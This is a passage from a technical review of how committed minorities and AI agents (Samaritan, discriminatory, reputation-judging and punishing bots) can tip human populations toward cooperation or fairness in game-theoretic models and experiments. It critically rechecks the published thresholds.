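Small changes to the rules change the threshold. Mistry and colleagues found in *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) that it falls to about 7% if only the listener updates. In *Effect of multiple degrees of ambivalence on the Naming Game* (2013), Treitman and Lim also let only listeners update, but varied how many times a person has to hear the other opinion before fully adopting it. Solving their equations gives a threshold of 7% for two hearings, 12% for three, 16% for four and 27% for ten. Baronchelli's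 review *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) reports thresholds between 10% and 40% in naming games where people differ in how committed they are.

The minority can be far smaller. In *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021), Iacopini and colleagues simulated conversations in groups of two to five, using contact data from a French high school. In an example run where group members did not always accept their group's consensus, one committed person among 327 overturned the convention.

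### The experiment behind the 25% figure

Centola, Becker and colleagues tested for a tipping point in people in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). They recruited 194 participants online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants met a random partner, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. A participant gained $0.10 if the two names matched and lost $0.10 if they did not, though total winnings could not fall below zero (*Supplementary Materials*, 2018). Participants then saw their partner's answer, but never learned who had given it.

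Once a group had settled on a name, confederates of the researchers began entering a different one and kept to it. Nobody could tell them from ordinary participants. In five groups the confederates made up at most 21% of the group, and all five attempts failed. By the end, an average of only 6% of the other participants in these groups were using the new name. In the other five groups the confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and all five attempts succeeded. Minorities of 25% to 27% got between 72% and 100% of the other participants to switch, and the one at 31% got everyone to switch. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

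This is good evidence that human groups have tipping points, since Centola and colleagues set the size of the minority themselves and the outcomes divided cleanly. It is weaker evidence for the exact threshold. In a group of 24, each person is about 4% of the total, so the experiment could hardly have located it more precisely than between 21% and 25%.

The researchers had predicted a threshold near 25% from a model in which people use whichever name they have seen most often in their last 12 encounters. The model correctly predicted about 80% of the participants' choices, and its tipping point for large populations is 24.2%. The minority need not be close to half because people's memory is limited. If 24% of the population use the new name, about 1% of people will by chance have seen it in most of their last 12 encounters. They start using it, so others see it more often and some of them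 switch too. If only 15% use it, fewer than one person in a thousand will have seen it that often.

People with longer memories are harder to mislead by chance, and a memory of 100 encounters raises the model's threshold to 40%. As in the stag hunt under strong selection, the threshold approaches half the population as people respond more accurately to payoffs. If a match on the new name is worth twice as much as a match on the old one, the threshold falls below 10%. Centola and colleagues say they don't expect 25% to be a universal value.

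The 25% threshold should not be applied to cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Once a group has switched to a new naming convention, its members earn as much as they did before, and anyone who goes back to the old name loses money. Participants therefore had a selfish reason to join the confederates once enough others had. Players in a prisoner's dilemma never have this reason, because a defector earns more than a cooperator even when everyone else cooperates.

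The stag hunt lies between the two. As with a convention, players benefit from joining an established majority. But a player who cooperates too early loses 0.5 against each defector, while a defector who meets another defector loses nothing. Cardillo and Masuda called for an experiment like this one to test their results in people.

### Committed minorities among language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with language models in place of people. Two copies of the same model each chose a letter, Q or M. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt included its last few rounds and an instruction to maximise its own points, but did not mention that it belonged to a larger population.

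To test committed minorities, the researchers gave every agent a memory in which all the recent choices were the same letter. They then added agents that always chose the other letter, and looked for the smallest number that could overturn the convention. In all four models, M was the "stronger" letter, meaning that populations starting from scratch settled on it more often.

| Model | Agents in total | Committed agents needed to overturn M, the stronger letter | Committed agents needed to overturn Q, the weaker letter |
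| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The spread from zero to 67% is remarkable, since the letters mean nothing and have the same payoffs. Ashery and colleagues could not have predicted it by questioning agents one at a time. A Llama 3.1 agent with no history picked the two letters about equally often, but all 40 populations of such agents that started from scratch settled on M. The bias came from how agents reacted to particular sequences of successes and failures.

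For most of the models, the figures describe how many agents can overturn a convention within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might succeed given more time. All four models date from 2023 or 2024 and are probably a poor guide to current ones. The experiment also included no people and no temptation to defect. Still, it gives reason not to assume that two behaviours with equal payoffs are equally easy to spread. If people have a similar hidden bias towards one behaviour, the minority needed to shift them towards it could be very different from the minority needed to shift them away.

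### When no share of zealots is enough

In most of these models, people are twice as likely to copy a behaviour that is twice as common. Kitching and colleagues instead made the rate at which people adopt an opinion proportional to its share of the population raised to a power q. When q is 1, influence is proportional to numbers. Majorities have disproportionately large influence when q is above 1, and minorities do when q is below 1.

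There is a tipping point if q is above 1. Kitching and colleagues' equation puts it at about 7% of the population for q = 1.31, 17% for q = 2 and 25% for q = 3. With q = 3, people in effect consult three others and switch only if all three agree. Below the tipping point, Kitching and colleagues calculated that a population of 100 with q = 3 and few zealots would take around 10^50 generations to reach consensus.

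If q is below 1, no share of zealots can bring an infinite population to consensus. Suppose q is 0.5 and only 1% of the population still disagree with the zealots. Those dissenters have the influence of a group ten times their size, since the square root of 0.01 is 0.1. As their number shrinks, their influence shrinks more slowly, so at some point they begin to win people back. Without zealots, opinion divides evenly, and adding zealots shifts it only gradually. For q = 0.5, the equation gives 55% of ordinary people agreeing with the zealots when zealots are 10% of the population, and 63% when they are 30%.

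Kitching and colleagues found that consensus is also unstable for q below 1 in their evolutionary games, whatever the payoffs. That could be a serious problem for tipping a population into cooperation, because the psychologist Bibb Latané's experiments on social influence gave exponents of about 0.24 and 0.46. But a study of how languages spread gave 1.31, so q seems to vary with what people are copying, and nobody can assume a value for cooperation. A small q also matters less to an operator who wants only a cooperative majority than to one who needs everyone to cooperate.

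### If the agents are withdrawn

In the stag hunt, cooperation can persist after the zealots are removed. If the operator switches the agents off once everyone cooperates, the barrier reappears at p = 0.5, but the population is already above it, so cooperation would recover even if nearly half the people stopped cooperating. At β = 10, zealots must make up 28% of the population to establish cooperation from nothing, but they aren't needed to maintain it.

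The operator could remove the zealots as soon as more than half of the ordinary players cooperate. Removing them slightly too early would undo the gains. For example, when zealots make up 28% of the population and 40% of ordinary players cooperate, 57% of the whole population cooperates and that share is rising. Without the zealots, only 40% cooperate, which is below the 50% barrier, so cooperation collapses.

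The prisoner's dilemma has no tipping point beyond which cooperation sustains itself, so the operator would have to keep the agents running indefinitely. The rate equation for the donation game with c = 0.5 gives the speed at which cooperation declines without zealots. Once 1% of a large population defect, defection reaches 99% after about 38 reconsiderations per person at β = 1, and about 370 at β = 0.1. If people reconsidered once a day, that would take about five weeks or a year, respectively. Cooperation therefore declines more slowly under weak selection, which is also when zealots are most effective. In the snowdrift game with the payoffs given earlier, the population returns to half cooperating and half defecting once the zealots are gone.

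Centola and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether a new convention outlasts the minority that introduced it, because the confederates kept entering the new name until the game ended. The incentives suggest it would, since by the end anyone who returned to the old name would usually lose money.

Ashery and colleagues tested how stable established conventions were without committed agents. With three of the four models, populations kept whichever letter they started with. A Llama 3.1 population kept M, but switched to M immediately when all its agents started with Q. Ten committed agents out of 24 could get a Llama 3.1 population to adopt Q, but the other agents would presumably drop it soon after the ten left.

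## Should the agents help everyone, or only those who cooperate?

A Samaritan AI helps people however they behave, so it gives nobody a reason to cooperate. A Discriminatory AI helps only cooperators, which gives people a reason to cooperate, but a defector who meets one sees it defect and has no good example to copy. Booker and colleagues compared the two agents in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and found that Samaritans do better under weak selection, and Discriminatory AIs only under strong selection. *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), the published version, reached the same conclusion. All of this evidence comes from mathematical models or simulations.

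The Discriminatory AI predicts its partner's move and makes the same one. It mirrors only the person it is facing, unlike agents that mimic how people in general behave. (In the ultimatum game, discriminatory agents make fair offers only to people who would refuse less.)

### The imitation term and the payoff term

The model has N people and M agents in a well-mixed population. Booker and colleagues assume that people try out a new behaviour so rarely that one behaviour has always taken over before anyone tries another. The people therefore alternate between all cooperating and all defecting, and the stationary distribution gives the share of time they spend in each state. The ratio described earlier, r = G × e^(βF), compares a lone cooperator's chance of taking over with a lone defector's. The people spend r/(1 + r) of the time cooperating, and selection favours cooperation when r is above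 1.

To derive r, take each possible number k of human cooperators from 1 to N − 1, divide the chance of gaining a cooperator by the chance of losing one, and multiply all the results together. With Samaritans, each of these ratios is

(k + M)/k × e^(β × payoff advantage of cooperating)

The fraction (k + M)/k appears because a defector can copy any of k people or M agents. With ten Samaritans, the fraction is 11 when one person cooperates and only 1.1 when 99 do, so the Samaritans' example counts for most when cooperators are rare. Multiplying the fractions gives the imitation term G, and adding up the payoff advantages gives the payoff term F. For the donation game, the results simplify to:

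- Samaritan AI: G = (N − 1 + M)! / ((N − 1)! × M!) and F = −(N − 1) × (c + b/(N + M − 1))
- Discriminatory AI: G = 1 and F = (N − 1) × ((M − 1)(b − c) − Nc) / (N + M − 1)

For Discriminatory AIs, G is 1 because nobody ever learns anything new by copying them, and F turns positive once there are enough of them. Malicious AIs, which always defect, have the same F as Samaritans in this game, and their G is one divided by the Samaritans' G. (The preprint prints that G with an extra factor of M + 1, which looks like a slip.)

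### An example with 100 people

With 100 people, a benefit b of 4 and a cost c of 1, ten Samaritans still make G about 4 × 10^13, but F is now −102.6. The logarithm of G is 31.4, so selection favours cooperation only if β is below 31.4/102.6, or about 0.31.

Discriminatory AIs favour cooperation at every β above zero if F is positive, and at none if it is negative. F is positive when (M − 1) × 3 exceeds 100, which takes at least 35 AIs, or 26% of everyone. Even then, the table shows that the effect can be very small.

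| Agents added to 100 people | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 Samaritan | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 Discriminatory | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 35 Samaritan | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 35 Discriminatory | 54% | 68% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 50 Samaritan | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 Discriminatory | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The entries are the share of time the population spends cooperating, according to the formula of Booker and colleagues.

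When β is small, the Discriminatory AIs' incentive has little effect, while the Samaritans' example keeps almost all of its influence. As β increases, the incentive becomes strong and the example becomes weak. A defector who meets a Samaritan copies it 47% of the time at β = 0.1 and 0.6% of the time at β = 5.

The two values of F differ by (N − 1) × Mb/(N + M − 1), which is the total benefit that Discriminatory AIs withhold from defectors over all the steps. The advantage of discriminating is β times this amount, and the Samaritans' offsetting advantage is ln G. The two advantages are equal at β = 0.72 with 35 agents of either kind. With ten agents they are equal at β = 0.86, but neither kind achieves anything at that β.

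Booker and colleagues describe weak selection as a slow-moving society that is cautious about change, and strong selection as a fast-moving one. That reading doesn't fit the Fermi rule well. Under weak selection (β = 0.1), people who compare themselves with someone who behaves differently switch about half the time, which isn't cautious. A society could change quickly or slowly at any value of β.

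### Full defection is not a resting state

The calculation assumes that a population of defectors keeps defecting until someone tries another strategy. That is correct with Discriminatory AIs, because defectors who meet them see only defection to copy, but not with Samaritans, because defectors always have a Samaritan to copy. The equation that Booker and colleagues give for large populations includes this effect, since cooperation in it always grows from zero.

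This changes the numbers a great deal. In the example with ten Samaritans at β = 0.5, the formula gives the share of time spent cooperating as about two parts in a billion. Under the model's own update rule, gains and losses balance when 15 of the 100 people cooperate, and the population hovers around that level. At β = 0.2, the formula gives practically 100%, but gains and losses balance at 43 people, and the population takes roughly 2,000 updates per person to reach full cooperation from there by chance.

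At β = 0.5, reaching full cooperation takes trillions of updates per person, and a single defector then has about a one in three chance of undoing it. The sudden flip at β = 0.31 is therefore a product of the method, and the real decline is gradual.

The large-population equations avoid the problem. With Discriminatory AIs, cooperating has a payoff advantage of αb − c, where α is the agents' share of the whole population. At any selection strength, cooperation takes over if α exceeds c/b and dies out if it doesn't. The threshold is the same for Mobilia's facilitators, which also reward only cooperators and give players no example to copy. With b = 4 and c = 1, the two kinds of AI compare as follows.

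| Agents' share of everyone | Samaritan, β = 0.1 | Samaritan, β = 1 | Samaritan, β = 5 | Discriminatory, any β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 100% | 6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 20% | 100% | 15% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 30% | 100% | 25% | 0.3% | 100% |

The entries are the share of people who end up cooperating, provided that a few cooperate at the start.

On these figures, the choice depends as much on the number of agents as on selection strength. When agents make up less than a quarter of the population, Discriminatory AIs achieve nothing, so Samaritans are at least as good however strong selection is. Above a quarter, Discriminatory AIs get everyone to cooperate, and Samaritans can match them only when selection is weak.

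Samaritans are still much faster there. When agents make up 30% of the total population and β is 0.1, Samaritans get 99% of people to cooperate after about 40 updates per person, even if no one cooperates at the start. Discriminatory AIs need about 1,300 updates per person, and they need some cooperators at the start.

If cooperation fails to spread, people are also worse off with Discriminatory AIs than with Samaritans. When everyone defects in the 100-person example, ten Samaritans still raise each person's average payoff by 0.37 per encounter, while ten Discriminatory AIs help nobody.

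### When the agent misjudges people

Booker and colleagues assume that the Discriminatory AI always recognises its partner's intentions, and they list this among the model's limitations. The effect of errors is easy to work out from their payoffs. Suppose the agent mistakes cooperators for defectors, and defectors for cooperators, each with probability e. A cooperator then receives (1 − e)b on average from an agent and a defector receives eb, so the reward for cooperating shrinks from b to (1 − 2e)b. The required share of agents rises from c/b to

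c / ((1 − 2e) × b)

With b = 4 and c = 1, agents that help only cooperators have to make up 31% of a large population if they misjudge people 10% of the time, and 42% if they misjudge them 20% of the time. With 100 people, the minimum is 35 agents if they make no errors, 47 at a 10% error rate and 74 at 20%. If the error rate is above 37.5%, no number of agents is enough. Refusing a cooperator by mistake does as much damage as helping a defector by mistake. Samaritans don't have to judge who cooperates, so these errors don't affect them.

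In a one-shot game, the agent also has to judge its partner before the partner has acted. Booker and colleagues suggest that it might use the partner's reputation, which raises the question of who decides what counts as good conduct.

### People who treat a machine's example differently

Samaritans also have a weakness, because they depend on people being willing to copy a machine. Zimmaro and colleagues found that when people can tell AI agents from humans, cooperation rises if people ignore how well an AI agent is doing.

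In the large-population equation, if people disregard the AI's performance, a defector copies a Samaritan half the time, however poorly the Samaritan does. Samaritans then convert at least one person for every two Samaritans, even under very strong selection. When Samaritans make up 20% of the whole population and β = 5 between people, cooperation among people rises from 0.2% to 13%.

People might regard a machine's behaviour as irrelevant to their own. If they ignore the AI's example nine times out of ten, Samaritan AIs, which help everyone, convert nine tenths fewer people to cooperation, provided they were not already converting everyone. If people always ignore it, Samaritans have no effect in the donation game. Discriminatory AIs, which help only cooperators, remain as effective as before because nobody was learning cooperation from them anyway. A designer who doubts that people will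 copy a machine therefore has a reason to prefer discriminatory AIs, even where selection is weak.

### Agents that refuse to play

Some simple agents neither set an example of cooperation nor judge anybody. *Small Bots, Big Impact* (Sharma, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses an optional prisoner's dilemma, in which ordinary players can cooperate, defect or opt out. Opting out gives both players the same small, certain payoff. The researchers added bots that always made the same choice or picked at random.

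In a well-mixed population without bots, everyone ends up opting out. Defectors displace cooperators, but then do worse than people who opt out, because two defectors who meet earn nothing. Adding bots that always opt out doesn't change this outcome, because everyone who meets a bot gets the same payoff, and anyone who imitates one opts out, as people already do.

Cooperative bots can bring about cooperation in the same population if people care little about payoffs, but defectors take over when imitation is strong. Sharma and colleagues' main figure uses an imitation strength of 10 (their equivalent of β). At that strength, their equations show that full cooperation is stable only if the dilemma is mild and there are enough bots. The bots must make up 18% of the total population if the benefit of cooperating is 51 times the cost, and 63% if it is 11 times the cost.

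On a square grid, the bots that opt out become useful. The three behaviours chase one another there: defectors invade cooperators, people who opt out invade defectors, and clusters of cooperators invade people who opt out. The bots keep this last group supplied, which weakens the defectors. Sharma and colleagues ran 100 × 100 grids in which the benefit was three times the cost:

- With bots on 10% of the sites, the chase continued with fewer defectors.
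- With bots on 40%, defectors died out and cooperators spread into most of the territory of those who had opted out.
- With bots on 50%, defectors also died out, but the bots walled in the clusters of cooperators, and cooperation was lower than at 40%.

So an agent can promote cooperation by spreading another behaviour that happens to be bad for defectors. The result is fragile because it requires the grid, strong imitation and a suitable number of bots. Under weak imitation, most people on the grid opted out. By contrast, at an imitation strength of 10, the cooperative bots could lower cooperation on the grid, though they raised it in the well-mixed population.

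*Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs* (2024) examines bots that do not play the game but raise or lower their neighbors' payoffs. On networks, bots that lowered payoffs promoted cooperation better than bots that raised them. As the title indicates, more cooperation did not necessarily leave people better off, so the cooperation rate alone is not enough to judge the agents.

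### Agents that judge by reputation

An agent that helps only those who cooperate can use reputation to decide whom to help. Two modelling studies from the University of Amsterdam put such agents into populations with indirect reciprocity, in which people help those with a good reputation and hope to earn one themselves.

In the model of Pires and Santos (2024), in *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, one player decides whether to help another at a cost, and an observer then labels the first player good or bad. Everyone learns the label. A person can always help, never help, or discriminate by helping only those labelled good, and people copy strategies under the Fermi rule. The observer follows one of four social norms:

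- Image Score: anyone who helps is good, and anyone who refuses is bad.
- Simple Standing: the only bad act is to refuse a good person.
- Stern Judging: helping a good person and refusing a bad person are good, and the opposites are bad.
- Shunning: the only good act is to help a good person.

In a population of 100 where the benefit was twice the cost, people mostly never helped. Replacing a few of them with discriminating agents reversed this under Image Score, Simple Standing and Stern Judging. Four agents were enough to make selection favour people who discriminated. When the benefit was only 1.1 times the cost, the change under Simple Standing and Stern Judging took about 15% of the population, compared with 5% before. (The text prints these as 0.15% and 0.05%, but a single agent in 100 is already 1%.)

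Booker and colleagues' agents would have to exceed 50% of a large population at the first of these cost ratios and 91% at the second. The gap probably arises because people in their model can only cooperate or defect, so the agents have to supply the whole reward for cooperating. In Pires and Santos's model, people can adopt the discriminating rule themselves, and everyone who does also helps people in good standing.

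Pires and Santos reran the model without letting people copy the agents, to find out how much of the effect came from copying. The agents had a weaker effect, but the pattern stayed the same. Copying therefore explained only part of the effect, and a population that refused to imitate machines would still respond to these agents.

In this setting, Samaritans, the agents that always cooperate, added their own donations to the total but left cooperation among everyone else largely unchanged. Even a few agents that never helped destroyed whatever cooperation existed.

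The discriminating agents did not succeed under Shunning when their reputations depended on their actions, because most people under that norm had bad reputations, including those who discriminated. They succeeded only when everyone automatically regarded them as good, whatever they did, because people could then earn a good reputation by helping them. When everyone automatically regarded the agents as bad, a small number of them still increased cooperation under the other three norms. Larger numbers reduced it, because the agents often refused to help one another and lowered people's reputations.

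The impact of errors in reputations also depended on the norm. Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, the agents' effect persisted until errors were quite frequent, and then fell sharply. Under Image Score and Shunning, errors made a visible difference from a rate of about 1%.

### When people disagree about who is good

It is optimistic to assume that reputations are public and everyone agrees on them. If opinions are private, someone who refuses to help a person they consider bad may look like a defector to an observer who considers that person good. The observer then thinks less of the refuser, others disagree with that judgment, and disagreement about reputations spreads. Researchers call this the punishment dilemma.

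Pires and Santos (2025), in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, added a single agent to such a population, which is equivalent to adding many agents that share one set of opinions. The size of the intervention is the share of a person's encounters that are with the agent. In the main results, people never copy the agent. They also judge it only by whether it helps, regardless of whether the recipient deserved help. This assumption about judgment is based on evidence that people judge machines by their actions and humans by their intentions.

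| Norm among people | Without the agent | With a discriminating agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image Score | modest cooperation | rises as encounters with the agent become more common |
| Simple Standing | almost none | very high even with few encounters |
| Stern Judging | almost none | jumps to nearly universal once encounters are common |
| Shunning | almost none | jumps to nearly universal once encounters are common |

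The equations show why the norms need such different numbers of agents. If nobody else discriminates between cooperators and defectors, a cooperator can do better than the surrounding defectors only through the agent's help, so the agent has to tell the two apart. It judges people partly by how they treat others, and under the more complicated norms those judgements depend on its opinion of the people being treated well or badly.

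Without errors and with a benefit three times the cost, a lone cooperator starts to out-earn defectors when the agent takes part in 33% of encounters under Image Score, 50% under Simple Standing, 58% under Shunning and 67% under Stern Judging. The Image Score figure is again c/b, because under that norm the agent recognises cooperators perfectly. These thresholds can be lower if some people also discriminate, since they reward cooperators too.

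After the change, most people cooperated with everyone and only some discriminated. Pires and Santos interpret this as delegation: once the agent withholds help from defectors, people can stop doing so themselves. Cooperation then depends on the agent and could suffer if the agent is withdrawn. They also found widespread cooperation did not require people to agree about one another. The agent reduced disagreement under Simple Standing and Stern Judging but increased it under Shunning.

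An agent that always cooperated lowered cooperation under Image Score and Simple Standing. People in this model couldn't copy the agent, so it couldn't set an example. It also helped people with a bad reputation as readily as people with a good one, so a good reputation brought no advantage when dealing with it.

The agent generally did more good when people judged it leniently. When they applied the same norm to the agent as to one another, cooperation improved under Simple Standing, and the jump in cooperation occurred at a smaller benefit under Stern Judging but a larger one under Shunning. Pires and Santos stress that they are not recommending algorithmic discrimination, and in the earlier paper they raise the ethical problem of autonomous systems dictating which actions are acceptable.

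*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports the closest evidence from people, an experiment in which 1,152 participants played social dilemma games with language-model agents that had a selfish, cooperative or fair persona. Only the fair agents got people to cooperate as much as they did with other people. This counts against simple Samaritans, which always cooperate, but it doesn't show that the Discriminatory AI would do better. The Discriminatory AI responds perfectly to what its partner is about to do, whereas the fair agents talked to their partners beforehand and, like the human participants, sometimes broke promises to cooperate.

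## Does setting a fair example work better than refusing unfair offers?

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to share a sum of money with a receiver. If the receiver accepts, each keeps their share, and if the receiver refuses, both get nothing. A receiver who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who knew this would offer as little as possible. An AI agent can discourage low offers by making fair offers itself or by refusing unfair ones. In the models, refusing usually works better because it reduces what unfair proposers earn.

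*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* compares the two in a model where each player keeps one role, like employers and job applicants. The 100 human proposers offer either half the sum or a tenth of it. The 100 human receivers are either strict (they refuse a tenth) or lenient (they accept both offers). People copy others on their own side under the Fermi rule. AI proposers always offer half, and AI receivers always refuse a tenth. As in the model of Booker and colleagues, people try new behaviours very rarely, so those on the same side almost always behave alike.

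### What each kind of agent changes

A fair offer always earns the proposer 0.5. A low offer earns 0.9 from a lenient receiver and nothing from a strict one. If all the human receivers are lenient, AI receivers affect proposers' average payoffs as follows.

| AI receivers added to 100 lenient people | Share of all receivers | Payoff from low offers | Payoff from fair offers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
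| 0 | 0% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 17% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 58 | 37% | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 44% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.45 | 0.50 |

AI proposers give human receivers no reason to become strict, because they offer half to everyone. A strict receiver still loses 0.1 by rejecting a human's low offer. If all the human proposers make low offers, adding 14 AI proposers reduces the average loss from 0.10 to 0.09, and adding 100 reduces it to 0.05, but no number of them turns the loss into a gain. AI proposers don't change what human proposers earn either, so they can spread fair offers only through imitation.

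AI receivers also depend on imitation for part of their effect. Once every proposer offers half, strict and lenient receivers earn the same, so people drift towards strictness only because the AI receivers are always there to copy.

### How many agents it takes

Under weak selection (β = 0.1), the model's equations give a population that is fair on both sides about 98% of the time with just one AI receiver. A single AI proposer makes the human proposers fair but only some of the receivers strict. At β = 1, the receivers stay lenient even with 14 AI proposers.

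At β = 100, the paper reports that AI proposers alone achieve nothing and that about 58 AI receivers, or 37% of all receivers, are needed. For mixed teams, it reports that only the total number of AI proposers (M_P) and AI receivers (M_R) matters, following M_P + M_R = 58. For example, 38 AI proposers and 20 AI receivers would be enough.

The reported threshold of 58 AI receivers is doubtful. With 58, a low offer still earns more than a fair one, so at β = 100 a lone fair proposer has about a 1 in 10^299 chance of converting the others. The sum used to calculate this chance is about 10^315 with 57 AI receivers and 10^299 with 58. Ordinary computer arithmetic cannot represent numbers above about 10^308, so the threshold is probably just the point where the calculation stops overflowing.

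Without that limit, the published equations give a threshold of 76 AI receivers, or 43% of that side. They don't support the trade-off for mixed teams either, since they predict that a population with 38 AI proposers and 20 AI receivers would be unfair almost all the time. The threshold of 76 also describes an average over an extremely long run. At this selection strength, an unfair population would become fair in a realistic time only if low offers earned less than fair ones, which takes more than 80 AI receivers.

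### Rewarding people who refuse low offers

The paper's Discriminatory AI proposer predicts whether a receiver is strict, then offers half to strict receivers and a tenth to lenient ones. Compared with a lenient receiver, a strict one gains 0.4 from each of these agents and loses 0.1 by refusing each human's low offer, so one agent makes up for four such humans. If all 100 human proposers make low offers, strict receivers earn more than lenient ones once there are more than 25 agents, or 20% of all proposers. Once the receivers are strict, low offers earn nothing and the human proposers switch to fair ones.

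At β = 100, the paper reports that about eight of these agents, or 7% of all proposers, are enough. The same numerical problem probably affects this figure, because the overflow here stops at seven agents. The equations themselves give 13, still far fewer than the 76 AI receivers.

This rule penalises people who accept unfair offers rather than those who make them. A negotiating program designed to pay people as little as they would accept would behave much the same way.

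The rule also depends on perfect predictions. If the agent mistakes a strict receiver for a lenient one, it makes a low offer, and the receiver refuses and loses 0.5. With the paper's payoffs, being strict is worthwhile if there are at least 26 agents that make no errors, 33 that misjudge 10% of receivers, or 46 that misjudge 20%.

### Real offers are less unfair

In the model's unfair state, everyone offers a tenth and everyone accepts it. In experiments with people, however, receivers refuse offers of 10% about 90% of the time, and proposers most often offer 40% to 50%, according to research summarised in *Simulating Human Strategic Behavior* (2024). *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) gives an average human offer of about 40%, though this varies considerably between studies. If 90% of people refuse a tenth, offering it earns the proposer only 0.09 of the total on average, and people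 are already enforcing the fairness norm without AI agents.

A more realistic question is whether agents could get people who offer 40% to offer half. Under very strong selection, the payoffs imply that moving people from a low offer l to a fair offer h requires AI receivers to make up more than (h − l)/(1 − l) of all receivers, or Discriminatory AIs to make up more than l/h of all proposers. With h = 0.5, the two thresholds compare as follows.

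| Low offer | AI receivers needed | Discriminatory AI proposers needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 44% | 20% |
| 20% | 38% | 40% |
| 30% | 29% | 60% |
| 40% | 17% | 80% |

The paper's conclusion that Discriminatory AIs need fewer agents therefore holds under strong selection only if the low offer is below about 19%. Raising the low offer reduces what the proposer gains from being unfair, so fewer refusals are enough to cancel that gain. But a strict receiver also loses more by refusing the offer, and Discriminatory AIs have to make up for that loss.

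In the paper's results, averaged over selection strengths from 0.1 to 100, fairness became less common as the low offer rose, even with AI agents that follow fixed fair rules. The paper attributes this to unfair proposers earning more when the low offer is higher, but they actually earn less. A more likely reason is that receivers give up more by refusing, which slows the spread of strictness when selection is weaker.

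### When a group decides

Santos, Pacheco and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution of Collective Fairness in Hybrid Populations of Humans and Agents*, studied a game in which one proposer offers part of a sum to a whole group. If enough members accept, they share the offer equally, and otherwise nobody gets anything. The researchers first tested how the number of acceptances required affected offers among 400 people recruited online, without bots. In groups of ten, the average offer was 26.5% of the sum when one acceptance was enough and 35.4% when all nine receivers had to accept. In groups of five, it rose from 27.9% to 32.8%. So people offered more when a refusal was more likely to block the deal.

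The agents appear only in the model that Santos and colleagues built afterwards. Everyone in the model both makes and responds to offers, and an agent always makes high offers and refuses low ones. In a population of 100 playing in groups of ten, where an offer needed five acceptances, making 10% of the population agents led more than 80% of the population to behave this way in the long run. Without agents, fairness became common only when an offer needed eight or nine acceptances.

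Santos and colleagues give two reasons: people have more fair players to copy, and unfair proposals are more likely to fail. At first, the effect must come mostly from copying. Blocking a low offer takes refusals from at least five of the nine receivers, and with ten agents in the population, the chance of a group containing five of them is below 1 in 2,000. Selection is also weak in this model, so at β = 1, an unfair player surrounded by other unfair players still copies a fair one about 49% of the time. Santos and colleagues report similar results at β = 0.5 and 2, but with payoffs this small, selection is weak at those values too, so the 10% figure should not be expected to hold under strong selection.

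### Bots that punish defectors

In the ultimatum game, a receiver can block an unfair deal by refusing it. Enforcing cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma requires a separate punishment, which usually lowers the punisher's own payoff. People who cooperate but leave the punishing to others avoid that loss, which creates another free-rider problem. Some defectors also punish cooperators.

*Simple bots breed social punishment in humans* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2022) modelled all of these behaviours and added bots that always cooperate and always punish defectors. Punishing takes 0.1 from the punisher and 0.3 from the defector, while two players who cooperate earn 1 each. In a well-mixed population where bots made up a third of all players, nearly everyone came to cooperate and punish, as long as the gain from defecting was less than 0.3. Below that limit, which equals the penalty, a defector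 in a population of punishers loses more from being punished than they gain by defecting.

When defection has disappeared, punishers have nobody to punish, so they earn as much as other cooperators. People then drift towards the bots' behaviour, just as receivers drift towards strictness once all offers are fair. The bots solve the second-order free-rider problem by continuing to punish, whatever others do.

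The result is limited because a quarter of the ordinary players punish defectors from the start, so the bots do not have to introduce punishment. The effect also disappears, and defectors take over, when imitation strength (β) is above about 10.

Shen and colleagues found that conformity helped bots bring everyone to cooperate and punish. On a square grid where defecting gained 0.2, the bots had to make up only 15% of the population if people copied the most common behaviour 30% of the time. When people copied only on the basis of payoffs, even the largest number of bots tested was not enough.

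### How people judge machines that enforce norms

Some evidence from people supports using machines to enforce norms, because machines gained less trust than humans for being generous but about as much for punishing selfishness. In *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues, 2023), participants decided how much money to entrust to a player after seeing what that player had done. Sharing with another person, compared with not sharing, raised trust in humans by 54 percentage points and in bots by 45. Paying to punish someone for not sharing raised trust in humans by 21 points and in bots by 19, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

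In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) found a similar contrast among 2,658 people in the UK and the US. Participants won money if they correctly guessed how appropriate most others would rate an action. They rated a language model's refusal of an offer as no less appropriate than a human's. But they rated a language model's division of money as less appropriate than the same division by a human when the recipient could not refuse it. They also considered it more acceptable to reject a machine's offer than a human's.

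Neither experiment shows that machines make people fairer, because they measured trust and judgments, not whether participants later made better offers. Low offers from Discriminatory AIs could also make receivers more lenient, whereas the model relies on receivers becoming stricter. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* describes research in which people who had dealt with an unfair algorithm became less willing to punish an unfair human.

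### What refusals cost
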